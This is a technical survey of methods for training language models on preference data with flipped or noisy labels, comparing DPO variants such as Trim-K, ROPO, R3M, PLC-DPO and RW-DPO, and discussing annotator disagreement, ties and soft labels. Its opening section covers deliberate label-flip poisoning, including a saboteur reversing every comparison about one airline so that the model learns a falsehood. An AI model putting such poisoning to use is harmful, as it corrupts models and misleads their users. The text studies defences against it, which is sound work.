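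Deliberate sabotage is the hardest case because the false labels need not be random or extreme, but a bounded loss still limits the damage. Suppose someone reverses a share ε of the labels, choosing which ones freely. The sigmoid loss lies between 0 and 1, so the reversals change any model's average loss by at most ε. The model with the lowest average loss on the corrupted labels therefore has an average loss on the original labels at most 2ε above the lowest possible. With 5% of labels reversed, that gap is at most 0.10. DPO has no such limit because its loss on a single label can be arbitrarily large.

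This bound assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss, and it averages over all topics. If 5% of the comparisons concern one airline and the saboteur reverses all of them, the model can learn the opposite of the truth about that airline while staying within the bound.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the damage by choosing which comparisons to train on. They study log-linear policies, in which the margin is d = β(θ·v − b). Here v is the difference between the features of the output labeled better and those of the other, and b comes from the reference model. The gradient of the DPO loss is −βσ(−d)v. Reversing the label changes the signs of d and v, so the gradient becomes βσ(d)v. The difference between the two is

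βσ(d)v + βσ(−d)v = βv,

because σ(d) and σ(−d) add up to 1. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training, whatever the current parameters are. Its length, β‖v‖, doesn't depend on which output the label favors, so the developer can calculate it before training, even from corrupted data.

Trim-K ranks all N comparisons by how much the features of their two outputs differ, then removes the top K, where K is the largest number of labels the attacker could have reversed. Reversing the labels of these pairs would do the most harm, so Trim-K removes them without trying to identify which labels were reversed.

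Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient after trimming differs from the gradient on the full clean dataset by at most the sum of two errors:

1. the bias from training without the removed comparisons, which would exist even if all labels were correct;
2. the effect of surviving flips, which is at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the highest score left in the data.

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, K is 100, and the 100 highest scores are each 1.5 while the next is 0.5. Without trimming, an attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 100 × 1.5/1,000 = 0.15. With trimming, the flips that remain can shift it by at most 100 × 0.5/900 = 0.056. Trimming therefore improves the worst-case bound if the first error is below 0.094, but the paper's general formula shows only that this error is below 0.2. That formula always includes the full shift possible without trimming, here 0.15, so the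 general bound for Trim-K is never better than the one for plain DPO. Any real advantage depends on how well the remaining comparisons represent the removed ones.

Yang and colleagues divide the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss to get a bound on the learned parameters. This requires training to stay in a limited region around the reference model, because the curvature could otherwise be close to zero. A penalty for moving away from the reference parameters increases the curvature but adds a bias of its own.

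Soft-Trim-K keeps the K highest-scoring comparisons but gives the one at rank r a weight of exp[−(K + 1 − r)/τ]. With K = 100 and τ = 50, the weights rise from 0.14 for the highest score to 0.98 for the hundredth. The method approaches Trim-K as τ shrinks and DPO as τ grows. Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K both lose their guarantee if the attacker reverses more than K labels, but setting K too high removes or down-weights more good data.

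The tests used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels reversed. When the highest-scoring pairs were reversed, the divergence from the policy trained on clean data was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the best possible case for Trim-K, which removed every reversed label. Under an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen policy, the divergence was 0.118 for Trim-K with a penalty and 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty.

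### Surprising but correct labels

The main objection to redescending losses is that they suppress correct labels as well as wrong ones when those labels strongly contradict the model. Even if the model's margins are exactly right, evaluators who follow Bradley–Terry sometimes prefer the lower-scored output. The first row of the table gives the probability that a label contradicting the model reflects such a preference rather than an error, assuming 10% of labels flip at random. The other rows show the label's pull relative to its pull at a margin of 0.

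| | d = −1 | d = −2 | d = −4 | d = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the label is genuine | 77% | 55% | 14% | 2% |
| DPO | 1.46 | 1.76 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| Flip likelihood, 10% | 1.25 | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid loss; Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

At a margin of −2, a contradicting label is more likely to be genuine than flipped, but the sigmoid loss cuts its pull by more than half and Hölder-DPO by more than four fifths. No loss can avoid this problem entirely, because a single label contains too little information. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every flip among n comparisons with one label each requires margins of about log n. For 10,000 comparisons, every pair would need a margin of about 9, far more than most real pairs have.

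The objection is weaker when many labels contradict the model in the same way. Under a symmetric loss, if most labels on a kind of pair favor A, together they pull the model towards A at every margin, so training can still correct it, although slowly. This correction doesn't happen for isolated labels or minority views. If 30% of users want short answers, DPO can fit a 70% preference for long ones, while a symmetric loss pushes the model towards a 100% preference for long ones. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority's opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for following instructions or removing toxic language, but potentially harmful in discussions where people are forming opinions.

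One way to lose less information is to reduce the weight of only parts of a comparison. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives each token position its own weight, so that the model can learn from the sound parts of an answer even if the label is wrong. In the paper's theory, the weight should shrink exponentially with the product of the flip probability and the size of the gradient. Both are hard to obtain, so PORT instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens at the same position in the two answers. This is a rough substitute, since the tenth token of one answer is often unrelated to the tenth token of the other.

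## Finding suspect comparisons and dropping, down-weighting or reversing them

Limiting a flipped label's influence reduces its harm, but a developer who knew the label was flipped could reverse it and gain a correct one. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 labels on close pairs are flipped. If nobody knows which ones, the data are about as informative as 3,600 clean comparisons, by the factor (1 − 2ε)² again. Dropping the flipped comparisons leaves 8,000 clean ones, and reversing them gives 10,000. Most of the gain comes from finding the flips, but reversing them yields a quarter more data than dropping them.

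Flipped labels can't be identified perfectly, so the best action depends on precision, the share of flagged labels that are actually flipped. Reversing 1,000 flagged labels at 84% precision corrects 840 and makes 160 wrong. At 24% precision, it corrects 240 and makes 760 wrong. Near 50%, the flagged labels carry almost no information whether kept or reversed, so dropping them loses little.

Most methods flag labels that differ from a trained model's predictions. But even an accurate model's predictions differ from the labels of annotators who sincerely hold the minority preference, and reversing those labels would make a 70% preference look unanimous.

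### Ten reward models vote

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, using the same comparisons in a different order each time. They defined a comparison's preference strength as the preferred reply's reward minus the rejected reply's, averaged across the ten models. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the preference for refusing over supplying it had a strength of 9.16. The strength was only 0.003 for two similar replies to someone planning a running routine. About a quarter of the comparisons had a negative strength, which means the models, on average, scored the rejected reply higher despite having trained on the opposite label.

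To find out whether these labels were wrong, the researchers sorted held-out comparisons by strength, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the lowest group, 54.4% where strength was near zero and 95.6% in the highest group. Reversing the labels would therefore have raised agreement to about 84% in the lowest group but lowered it to about 46% near zero.

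They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The two tenths with the lowest strength produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and the next two produced models that did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made them useful. These results are weaker evidence of mislabeling than they seem. The comparisons had low strength because they contradicted the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them will learn the opposite pattern, even if every label records a genuine minority preference. GPT-4's labels are a more independent check, although GPT-4 may share the majority's biases.

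Wang and colleagues also tried milder remedies. On the strongest tenth of the data, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose, and smoothing the labels helped considerably. They also built the strength μ into the loss, which becomes −log σ(d − μ), where d is the margin. A clear pair then needs a large margin to reach a low loss. A suspect pair has a negative μ, which weakens its label. At a margin of 0, for example, setting μ to −5 reduces the label's weight from 0.5 to 0.007.

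### Reversing some labels and asking people about others

In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labels all the comparisons, and a reward model helps to find its mistakes. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the current labels and rank the comparisons by margin.
2. Trust the labels at the top of the ranking, where margins rise steeply.
3. Reverse the labels at the bottom, where margins are at least as negative as the trusted ones are positive, and send the next-lowest labels to human annotators.
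4. Train the next reward model on the trusted and human labels, leaving out part of the doubtful middle and repeating each human label several times so that the others do not drown it out.

This procedure used human labels for 6% of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. A language model trained on labels from the final reward model had a win rate of 58.1%, slightly higher than the 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels. These results reflect both automatic reversals and human corrections, so they do not isolate the effect of the reversals.

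### Dropping the highest losses

The simplest way to discard suspect labels is trimmed maximum likelihood, which *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses for reward learning. It searches for the parameters and the subset containing a fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that together give the highest likelihood. For any given parameters, the best subset is the comparisons with the lowest losses, so a natural algorithm is to train, drop the comparisons with the highest losses, and train again.

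Trimming also removes honest labels that contradict the model, which makes preferences look too certain. If evaluators prefer the better output 80% of the time and trimming removes half of the contrary labels, 89% of the remaining labels (80 of 90) favor that output. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, trimming had a relative error of 0.72 when no labels were flipped, compared with 0.16 for DPO.

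ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, uses the same alternation with a different loss. It gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and fixes the sum of the weights. The total loss is then lowest when the comparisons with the lowest losses get weight 1 and the rest get 0. Neither step can increase the total, so the procedure converges, but the labels it drops aren't guaranteed to be the flipped ones.

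The loss adds a multiple of the sigmoid loss to DPO's:

−log σ(d) + ασ(−d), with α = 14 by default.

With this mixture, a label at a margin of −4 influences training 31% as strongly as one at 0, and the figure never falls below about 25%. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on summary comparisons with some labels deliberately flipped, 60% of the fifth with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, compared with about 34% for DPO. ROPO's filter would therefore have dropped two correct labels for every three flipped ones.

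Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss cannot separate clean from flipped labels until training is nearly complete. With a 30% flip rate and true preferences of 60%, the model's probabilities would have to be within four percentage points of their final values to separate them. But for any one model, the DPO loss and the sigmoid loss rank comparisons in the same order, because both fall as the margin grows. The advantage of their method, ROPO, must therefore come from the model trained with its loss rather than from using that loss as a filter.

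Discarding a comparison also discards its prompt, which may cover a rare topic. ROPO therefore has the language model write new answers to the discarded prompts, pairs them with the original answers, and labels the original answers as better. It keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. Assuming that the original answers are better is risky if both were bad.

The results suggest that the changed loss helps more than filtering, although the paper calls filtering its most effective component. With 40% of labels flipped, the changed loss alone raised the win rate of Mistral-7B from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and then adding the new pairs lowered it to 87.7%. The loss also contributed more than filtering when 20% of labels were flipped.

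ROPO drops a fixed share of the data, and its developers recommend 20% because they believe 20 to 30% of preference labels are usually noisy. Such figures often come from disagreement rates, which overstate the error rate. If only 5% of labels are wrong, at least three quarters of the dropped comparisons are correctly labeled.

### An offset for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but give each one an offset δ that can account for a bad label. Their method, R3M, models the probability of the recorded label as σ(d + δ) and adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss. For a given margin, the best offset is

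δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − d, 0}.

With λ = 0.7, the logarithm is −0.85. A label with a margin of −4 gets an offset of 3.15, which raises the sum to −0.85, while a label with a margin above −0.85 gets no offset. In DPO, training alternates between updating these offsets and updating the language model.

Substituting the best offset into the gradient gives each label a weight of min{σ(−d), λ}. R3M therefore caps every label's weight at λ but never drops or reverses a label. In this example, even a label that strongly contradicts the model's ranking keeps a weight of 0.7. With λ below 0.5, even some labels that match the model's ranking receive offsets. At λ = 0.1, every label with a margin below 2.2 receives one, which includes every label at the start of DPO.

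Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned rewards is at most of the order of

(number of corrupted labels + number of reward values)/n.

This bound shrinks to zero only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If 10% of labels are wrong however large the dataset gets, collecting more data will not bring the bound to zero.

The theorem also provides little information about the offsets. It sets λ to 1/n and averages the loss over n comparisons, so each unit of offset adds 1/n to the objective through the penalty but always lowers the average loss by less than 1/n. The best offset is therefore zero for every comparison, and R3M becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. The guarantee holds, but it does not establish any advantage over training without offsets.

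### Mixing forward, reversed and tie losses

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, allow for three possibilities: a label may be clean, flipped or an arbitrary choice between equals. For each comparison, training proceeds as follows:

1. Standardize the margin by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. Compute a score for each state, which is z/0.55 for clean, −z/0.55 for flipped and −|z|/1.15 for a tie at the default settings, plus a constant for each state. Exponentiate the scores and rescale them into weights that sum to one.
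3. Use these weights to mix three losses. The forward loss −log σ(d) follows the label, the reversed loss −log σ(−d) opposes it, and the tie loss log(1 + e^|d|) pulls the margin towards zero.
4. Blend this mixture with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the mixture more influence when one state has most of the weight.

Suppose the three constants are equal. At z = −1, the flipped state gets 91% of the weight, the tie state 6% and the clean state 2%. At z = 0, each state gets a third. The fourth step treats this even split as complete uncertainty and falls back on plain DPO, so the pairs that look most like ties get no tie loss.

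Subtracting the average margin can also make a label look flipped when the model agrees with it. During successful training the average is positive, so a label can have a positive margin and still fall well below average. If margins have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a label with a margin of 0.2 has z = −0.8 and gets a flipped weight of 85%. In one test with 5% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO gave "flipped" the highest probability of any state for 26% of comparisons.

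### A reliability for each comparison

RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, is designed to leave most labels alone. It gives each comparison a reliability w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

1/2 + (w − 1/2)m, where m = 2σ(d) − 1.

Here m measures agreement between model and label, from −1 to 1. The formula is the flip likelihood with a separate flip rate, ε = 1 − w, for each comparison. A label has no effect at w = 1/2 and counts as reversed at w = 0, as with an annotator's reliability in Crowd-BT.

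With so much freedom, the best fit would set w to 0 for every label that the model contradicts, however slightly. RW-DPO prevents this with a penalty on u = −log w, which is zero when a label is fully reliable. The penalty is

λu − u²/(2a) until u reaches aλ, and aλ²/2 from there on.

The penalty rises fastest for the first reduction in reliability, at a rate of λ per unit of u. The rate then falls steadily to zero at u = aλ, so even a complete reversal has a finite penalty.

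Training alternates between the language model and the reliabilities. If the model agrees with a label, w returns to 1. Otherwise, let p = max{λ + (log w)/a, 0} be the current price. The new reliability is

min{1, p(1 − m) / [2|m|(1 + p)]},

which is 0 once the price is zero. To make one λ suit all stages of training, Luo and colleagues first divide the margins by a robust measure of their spread. Unlike PLC-DPO, they don't subtract the average, so a negative scaled margin always means that the model contradicts the label.

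The settings that they use to recover flips, λ = 1.72 and a = 0.70, lead to three outcomes:

- At a scaled margin of −0.8, the contradiction is too mild to pay the price, and w stays at 1.
- At −1.5, repeated updates lower w to 0.81, then 0.76, and it settles at about 0.71. The label keeps a weaker pull in its original direction.
- At −3, w goes through 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.25. By then the price is zero, and the next update sets w to 0.

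With the settings used in the paper's language model experiments, w cannot fall below about 0.54, so RW-DPO weakens suspect labels but never reverses them.

| Method | Which labels are suspect | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Low average margin across ten reward models | Reverse or smooth |
| RLTHF | Low margin under one reward model | Reverse the lowest and ask people about the next |
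| Trimming, ROPO | Highest losses | Drop |
| R3M | Margin below log(1/λ − 1) | Cap the pull |
| PLC-DPO | Margin well below average | Mix in the reversed loss |
| RW-DPO | Margin well below zero | Weaken, or reverse if the settings allow |

### Does reversal beat dropping or weakening?

Cho and colleagues tested the components of PLC-DPO on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using data with no artificially flipped labels. The table gives the win rate against DPO, averaged over four sets of prompts.

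| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.97% |
| Without the tie loss | 57.56% |
| Down-weighting only | 53.42% |
| Without reversal | 51.62% |
| Without the warm-up and the confidence weighting | 48.93% |

Reversal seems to matter much more than the tie loss, and down-weighting alone recovers only part of the gain. However, the researchers chose these four sets because they showed the clearest differences between versions. Over all seven sets in the main results, the full method averages 54.2%. One of the four sets has only 80 prompts, but excluding it leaves the order unchanged, with averages of 56.3% for the full method, 51.9% for down-weighting and 50.3% without reversal.

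A higher win rate does not prove that reversal repaired the right labels. Luo and colleagues trained language models on data with deliberately flipped labels and measured how much of each method's correction landed on those labels. PLC-DPO's share equaled the flip rate, as expected from random correction. RW-DPO's share was 1.7 to 2.6 times the flip rate, yet the two methods had nearly the same win rates. The measurement may understate how well PLC-DPO targeted flipped labels earlier in training, because it uses the final model, which may have fitted many of the flips.

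The same researchers tested detection more directly in simulations. In one set, they flipped 5 or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction, as when an annotator clicks carelessly on an easy question. The last column gives the angle between the true and estimated parameters. With the flips undone, this angle would be 4.5 degrees.

| Method | Flips found | Clean pairs flagged | Precision | Angle |
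|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | – | 8.6° |
| Flip likelihood | – | – | – | 5.3° |
| Trimming | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 5.4° |
| Offsets, as in R3M | 99% | 35% | 19% | 6.9° |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% | 6.4° |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 5.3° |

RW-DPO flagged far fewer clean pairs than PLC-DPO or the offsets, but simple trimming was at least as precise. The flip likelihood estimated the parameters just as accurately without flagging anything. It already gives little weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, so identifying them individually barely improves the estimate. A list of likely flips is still useful to a developer who wants to inspect or relabel them.

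These figures count every label that RW-DPO weakened. In a separate run with the flip-recovery settings, it completely reversed only 56% of the flips, although 99% of its reversals were correct. When the flips included pairs with margins as low as 1.5, it reversed 27%. The conditions also favored detection, because the model had the right form and, except in the flip-recovery run, every method was tuned with clean labels on a fifth of the comparisons.

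Detection added little when labels were flipped at random. At flip rates from 10 to 40%, RW-DPO had an average relative error of 0.381, compared with 0.385 for the flip likelihood. RW-DPO was more useful when no labels were flipped, with an error of 0.178 compared with 0.311, because it left most labels at full weight.

Flags were much less reliable in a real language model. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the injected flips and 11 to 13% of the clean labels. Its precision was 24% when 10% of the labels were flipped and 50% when 30% were. Reversing every flagged label would have made at least as many labels wrong as it corrected, so down-weighting them was the better choice. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because when two responses are close in quality, a single label gives little evidence of whether it was flipped.

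### When a model judges the labels it learned from

A model used to check the labels it was trained on may repeat the errors it learned from them. It misses flipped labels that it has memorised and flags correct labels that contradict a false pattern it has learned. Reversing those correct labels strengthens the pattern. Repeated correction can also make more labels look suspect at each pass, because down-weighting the labels that a model contradicts makes its next margins larger. RW-DPO rescales the margins at each pass partly for this reason.

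Some flipped labels go undetected because they match the model's existing preferences. Cho and colleagues measured how often PLC-DPO gave a flipped label a higher flipped weight than a clean one, where chance is 50%. With 20% of labels flipped, it did so 73% of the time. But when they flipped only labels on hard pairs, it did so 29% of the time at a flip rate of 5% and 49% at 20%. At the 5% rate, the flipped weight averaged 0.07 for flipped labels and 0.28 for the others. The model probably already favored the worse answer on many hard pairs, so the flipped labels agreed with it.

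The usual safeguard is a warm-up, in which the model trains by ordinary DPO before it starts correcting labels. PLC-DPO's default warm-up takes 7% of training, and only 1.9% of the total correction happens in the first fifth of training. On data with 20% of labels flipped, extending the warm-up to 30% raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. Detection only rose from 73.1% to 73.4%, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement. On data without injected flips, there was no clear trend: the win rate was 57.9% with no warm-up, 64.4% with a 15% warm-up and 59.1% with a 30% warm-up. The large loss in the earlier table came from removing both the warm-up and the confidence weighting, and the weighting may matter more.

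PLC-DPO also measures margins against a frozen reference model, which keeps the baseline from drifting as the trained model changes. The ablations do not test the effect of this safeguard separately. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margins can mislead when the two models share systematic errors.

An independent model can expose some mistakes that the trained model misses. On 8,000 held-out comparisons, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and PLC-DPO gave a disputed label a higher flipped weight than an undisputed one 77.9% of the time. This is reassuring about new labels, but it does not test whether the model memorises wrong labels during training, because it had not trained on these comparisons. The reward model also came from the same series as the one that judged most of the paper's win rates, so a bias in that series could make both results look better.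 The ten reward models of Wang and colleagues are even less independent. They all learned from the same labels, so averaging them removes the effects of training order but not the errors they all learned from those labels.

RW-DPO relies on its first DPO fit pointing in roughly the right direction. Luo and colleagues note that this can fail when flips depend on the outputs, because DPO then learns a tilted preference and RW-DPO stays near it. In simulations where flips followed a feature unrelated to the true preference, DPO's learned direction was 15.9 degrees from the true one at a flip rate of 10%, and RW-DPO reduced this to 13.9 degrees. At a flip rate of 40%, both methods were more than 58 degrees off.

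Fresh human labels had the largest measured effect. When Xu and colleagues ran their procedure for five rounds on Anthropic's dialogue data without new human labels, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With new human labels in each round, covering about 5% of the full dataset in total, it reached 87.7%. But the new labels had to outweigh the old ones. Accuracy after five rounds was just 75.8% when the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out comparisons whose labels were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

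## The view that much apparent noise is close calls and disagreement

Filtering and reversal both treat a label that strongly contradicts the model as a probable mistake. Some researchers argue that many such labels are honest answers from people who were undecided or had different preferences, so removing them loses information. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) traces this view to earlier research on language data, which found that disagreement can reflect ambiguous texts, subjective interpretation and differing values. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noise rates approaching 50% in public preference datasets. Random flips at that rate would leave almost nothing to learn from, so estimates this high probably include honest disagreement as well as error.

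### Three ways to get an 80–20 split

Suppose that 80% of the labels on a pair favor output A, and let Δ be the true score difference. Three different processes can produce this split:

- **Close call.** Everyone shares the same scores, and P(A) = σ(Δ). A modest difference of 1.39 gives 80%.
- **Random flips.** P(A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ). If A is obviously better, a 20% flip rate gives 80%.
- **Mixture of tastes.** P(A) = (1 − w)σ(Δ₁) + wσ(Δ₂), where a minority of size w has its own scores. If four fifths of people strongly prefer A and one fifth strongly prefer B, the result is again 80%.

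Tripling every score difference makes the close call clear, with 98.5% of labels favoring A, but leaves the other two splits at 80%. If the minority's preferences are the exact reverse of the majority's, so that Δ₂ = −Δ₁, the mixture formula becomes the flip likelihood with ε = w. A developer who corrects for 20% random flips would therefore erase the preferences of a 20% minority with the opposite taste. Random slips and minority tastes then differ only in their pattern across pairs and people. Slips occur across all annotators and topics, while a taste recurs among the same people on pairs that differ in the same respect, such as length.

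Whether labels are flipped at random or come from uncertain evaluators may matter little for deciding which output is better. Im and Li prove nearly the same accuracy guarantees for both cases, in a setting with two groups of examples whose preferences are opposite. The distinction matters more when a model has to learn how strong a preference is or how many people share it.

### Why one label cannot expose a flip

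Luo and colleagues give a limit on how accurately flipped labels can be detected. Even when the true margin d is known, the error rate is at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), which falls from 27% at a margin of 1 to 0.7% at a margin of 5. The limit assumes that a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, in which case the best rule is to call it flipped if it favors the lower-scored output. This rule is wrong whenever the evaluator really did prefer the lower-scored output, because an unflipped label then looks flipped and a flipped one looks normal.

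Usually far fewer than half of labels are flipped, which makes flagging harder to justify. At a flip rate of 10%, the most accurate policy for margins below log 9 (about 2.2) is to flag nothing and accept that one label in ten is wrong.

The limit also explains why finding every flip requires margins of order log n. Over n pairs with the same large margin, the best rule makes about n × e^(−|d|) mistakes, which falls below one only when |d| exceeds log n. With 10,000 pairs at a margin of 5, it makes about 67 mistakes. Collecting more pairs does not help, because each new pair adds another label that may be flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the pairs has margins below some constant, the chance of identifying every flip falls to zero as the dataset grows.

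Filters that flag labels at small margins can therefore remove more honest labels than flipped ones. Suppose there are 1,000 labels on pairs with a true margin of 1 and a 10% flip rate. Evaluators truly prefer the better output 73% of the time, and 315 of the labels favor the worse one. Of those 315, 73 are flips and 242 are honest. A filter that drops all 315 makes the preference look unanimous. Without filtering, 68.5% of labels favor the better output, which is much closer to the true 73%.

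### What several annotators add

Labeling each pair several times can separate close calls from mistakes on clear pairs. The table gives the probability of each split among five independent annotators, counting 4–1 and 1–4 as the same split.

| Split | Close call, 55% favor A | Clear pair, 10% slips |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 7% | 59% |
| 4–1 | 32% | 33% |
| 3–2 | 61% | 8% |

A 3–2 split is over seven times as likely on the close call as on the clear pair, but a lone dissenter is almost equally likely on both. Majority voting works well on the clear pair, cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.9%. On the close call, it picks the less popular output 41% of the time, and the resulting label looks certain whichever output wins.

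A developer cannot tell from label counts alone whether a comparison is a close call or whether 55% of the population firmly prefer A and 45% firmly prefer B. The developer also needs to know who gave each label, how strongly they felt, or whether they would give the same label again.

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 pairs, and annotators recorded whether each preference was clear or slight. About 26% of the annotations are ties, which suggests that close calls are common.

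Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging when annotators favored different outputs, unless they all called it a tie or had only slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five people score each output from 1 to 5. Annotators had significant preferences for opposite outputs on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, which makes those pairs hard to describe as close calls.

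To find out why people disagreed, three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the apparent causes, often more than one per pair. Besides length, common causes were formatting (20% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs) and underspecified prompts (20% and 22%). One underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. The first answer described the server in the first person, while the second imitated its command line.

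Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they inferred the causes from the outputs without asking the annotators. A careless click on one of two answers of different lengths would look like a preference for longer or shorter answers. Also, 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs involved hallucinations or other errors in the outputs, which some annotators may have missed.

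### How reward models treat a split

Standard reward models mostly do not reflect these splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores and measured the average gap between the two outputs' rewards. The gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. It was 1.34 where they had significant preferences for opposite outputs, which is closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for an agreed tie.

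A small margin is therefore a poor sign of a divided pair. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen undivided one, where guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model scored 0.46 when trained on majority labels and 0.44 when trained on every individual label. A likely reason is that features such as length both raise the predicted score and divide opinion. On such pairs the model predicts the majority's choice with high confidence, so a filter would wrongly treat the minority's labels as flips.

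Language models used as judges behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues tested one with a widely used prompt, and it named a winner on 73% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed and 76% of those where they were strongly divided. Win rates from such a judge are therefore weak evidence of whether a training method has preserved minority tastes.

### Soft labels and ties

The simplest way to keep the disagreement is to train on the share q of annotators who favor output A. With d as A's score minus B's, the loss is

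−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d).

Training on soft labels uses cDPO's loss, but replaces the constant smoothing rate with the measured share of annotators who preferred each response in a pair. Confidence-aware smoothing also varies the rate, but estimates it from the model's past mistakes instead of from several annotators. A 3–2 split gives a target of 60% and a margin of 0.41. Soft labels preserve annotators' slips as well as honest disagreement. If annotators slip 10% of the time on a clear pair, the target averages 90%, so the model still needs a correction for flips.

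Soft labels do not always beat majority labels. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama reward model on MultiPref, once with each kind of label. Majority labels gave higher accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%), while soft labels gave higher accuracy on the PPE-P benchmark (59.3% against 57.1%).

Annotators can also report that they see no difference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to two classical models that give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model,

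P(A better) = σ(Δ − log λ) and P(B better) = σ(−Δ − log λ),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With λ = 2, equal outputs tie a third of the time, and outputs with a score difference of 2 tie 15% of the time. A reported tie therefore pulls the margin towards zero, as PLC-DPO's tie loss does without any reported ties.

Many developers discard ties, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) warns that ignoring them biases the estimated strength of preferences. In the example with a score difference of 2, dropping the ties leaves 92.5% of the labels in favor of A, from which a Bradley–Terry model estimates a difference of 2.5. If annotators must instead choose, and break their ties at random, the estimate is 1.8. The size of the bias depends on how ties arise. In Davidson's model, the other classical one, dropping ties leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, so it loses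 data but causes no bias.

### Graded strength

Annotators often say how much better one output is than another, but developers often discard this information. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn each grade into a number, such as 0.75 when the first output is "slightly better", and use it as a soft label. They prove that finer grades make a model less prone to fit noise, as long as the average grade equals the share of people who prefer the first output. When they replaced two-way labels with five levels, a small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% to 81.0%. However, they generated the grades from another reward model in a way that guaranteed the average grade would equal this share.

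Real annotators can easily violate the condition. If everyone finds A slightly better, the average grade is 0.75, but 100% of them prefer A. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer A, which requires them to predict other people's opinions as well as give their own.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat grades as intervals of a noisy score difference and learn the boundaries from the data, rather than assigning a number to each grade. Suppose five grades have boundaries at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the score difference is 1. The model then predicts "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 35%, a tie 20%, and one of the two "worse" grades 18%. The Rao–Kupper model is the three-grade case with symmetric boundaries, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs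 and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared this approach with three rules of thumb: adding a fixed margin for strong preferences, giving strong preferences more weight in the loss, and assigning fixed soft labels. Their main version beat all three in seven of twelve combinations of base model, training dataset and benchmark, so its advantage is real but inconsistent. They also report that its mistakes on RewardBench had an average margin of 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Part of that reduction may come from a difference in scale, because their method penalises large boundaries and so probably shrinks all the scores.

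### Modeling the spread of opinion

A soft label of 50% can mean that nobody cares which output wins or that two groups care a great deal. Distributional reward models try to represent the difference by giving each output a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s, which stands for the variation between people. If rewards are normal and independent,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

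where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

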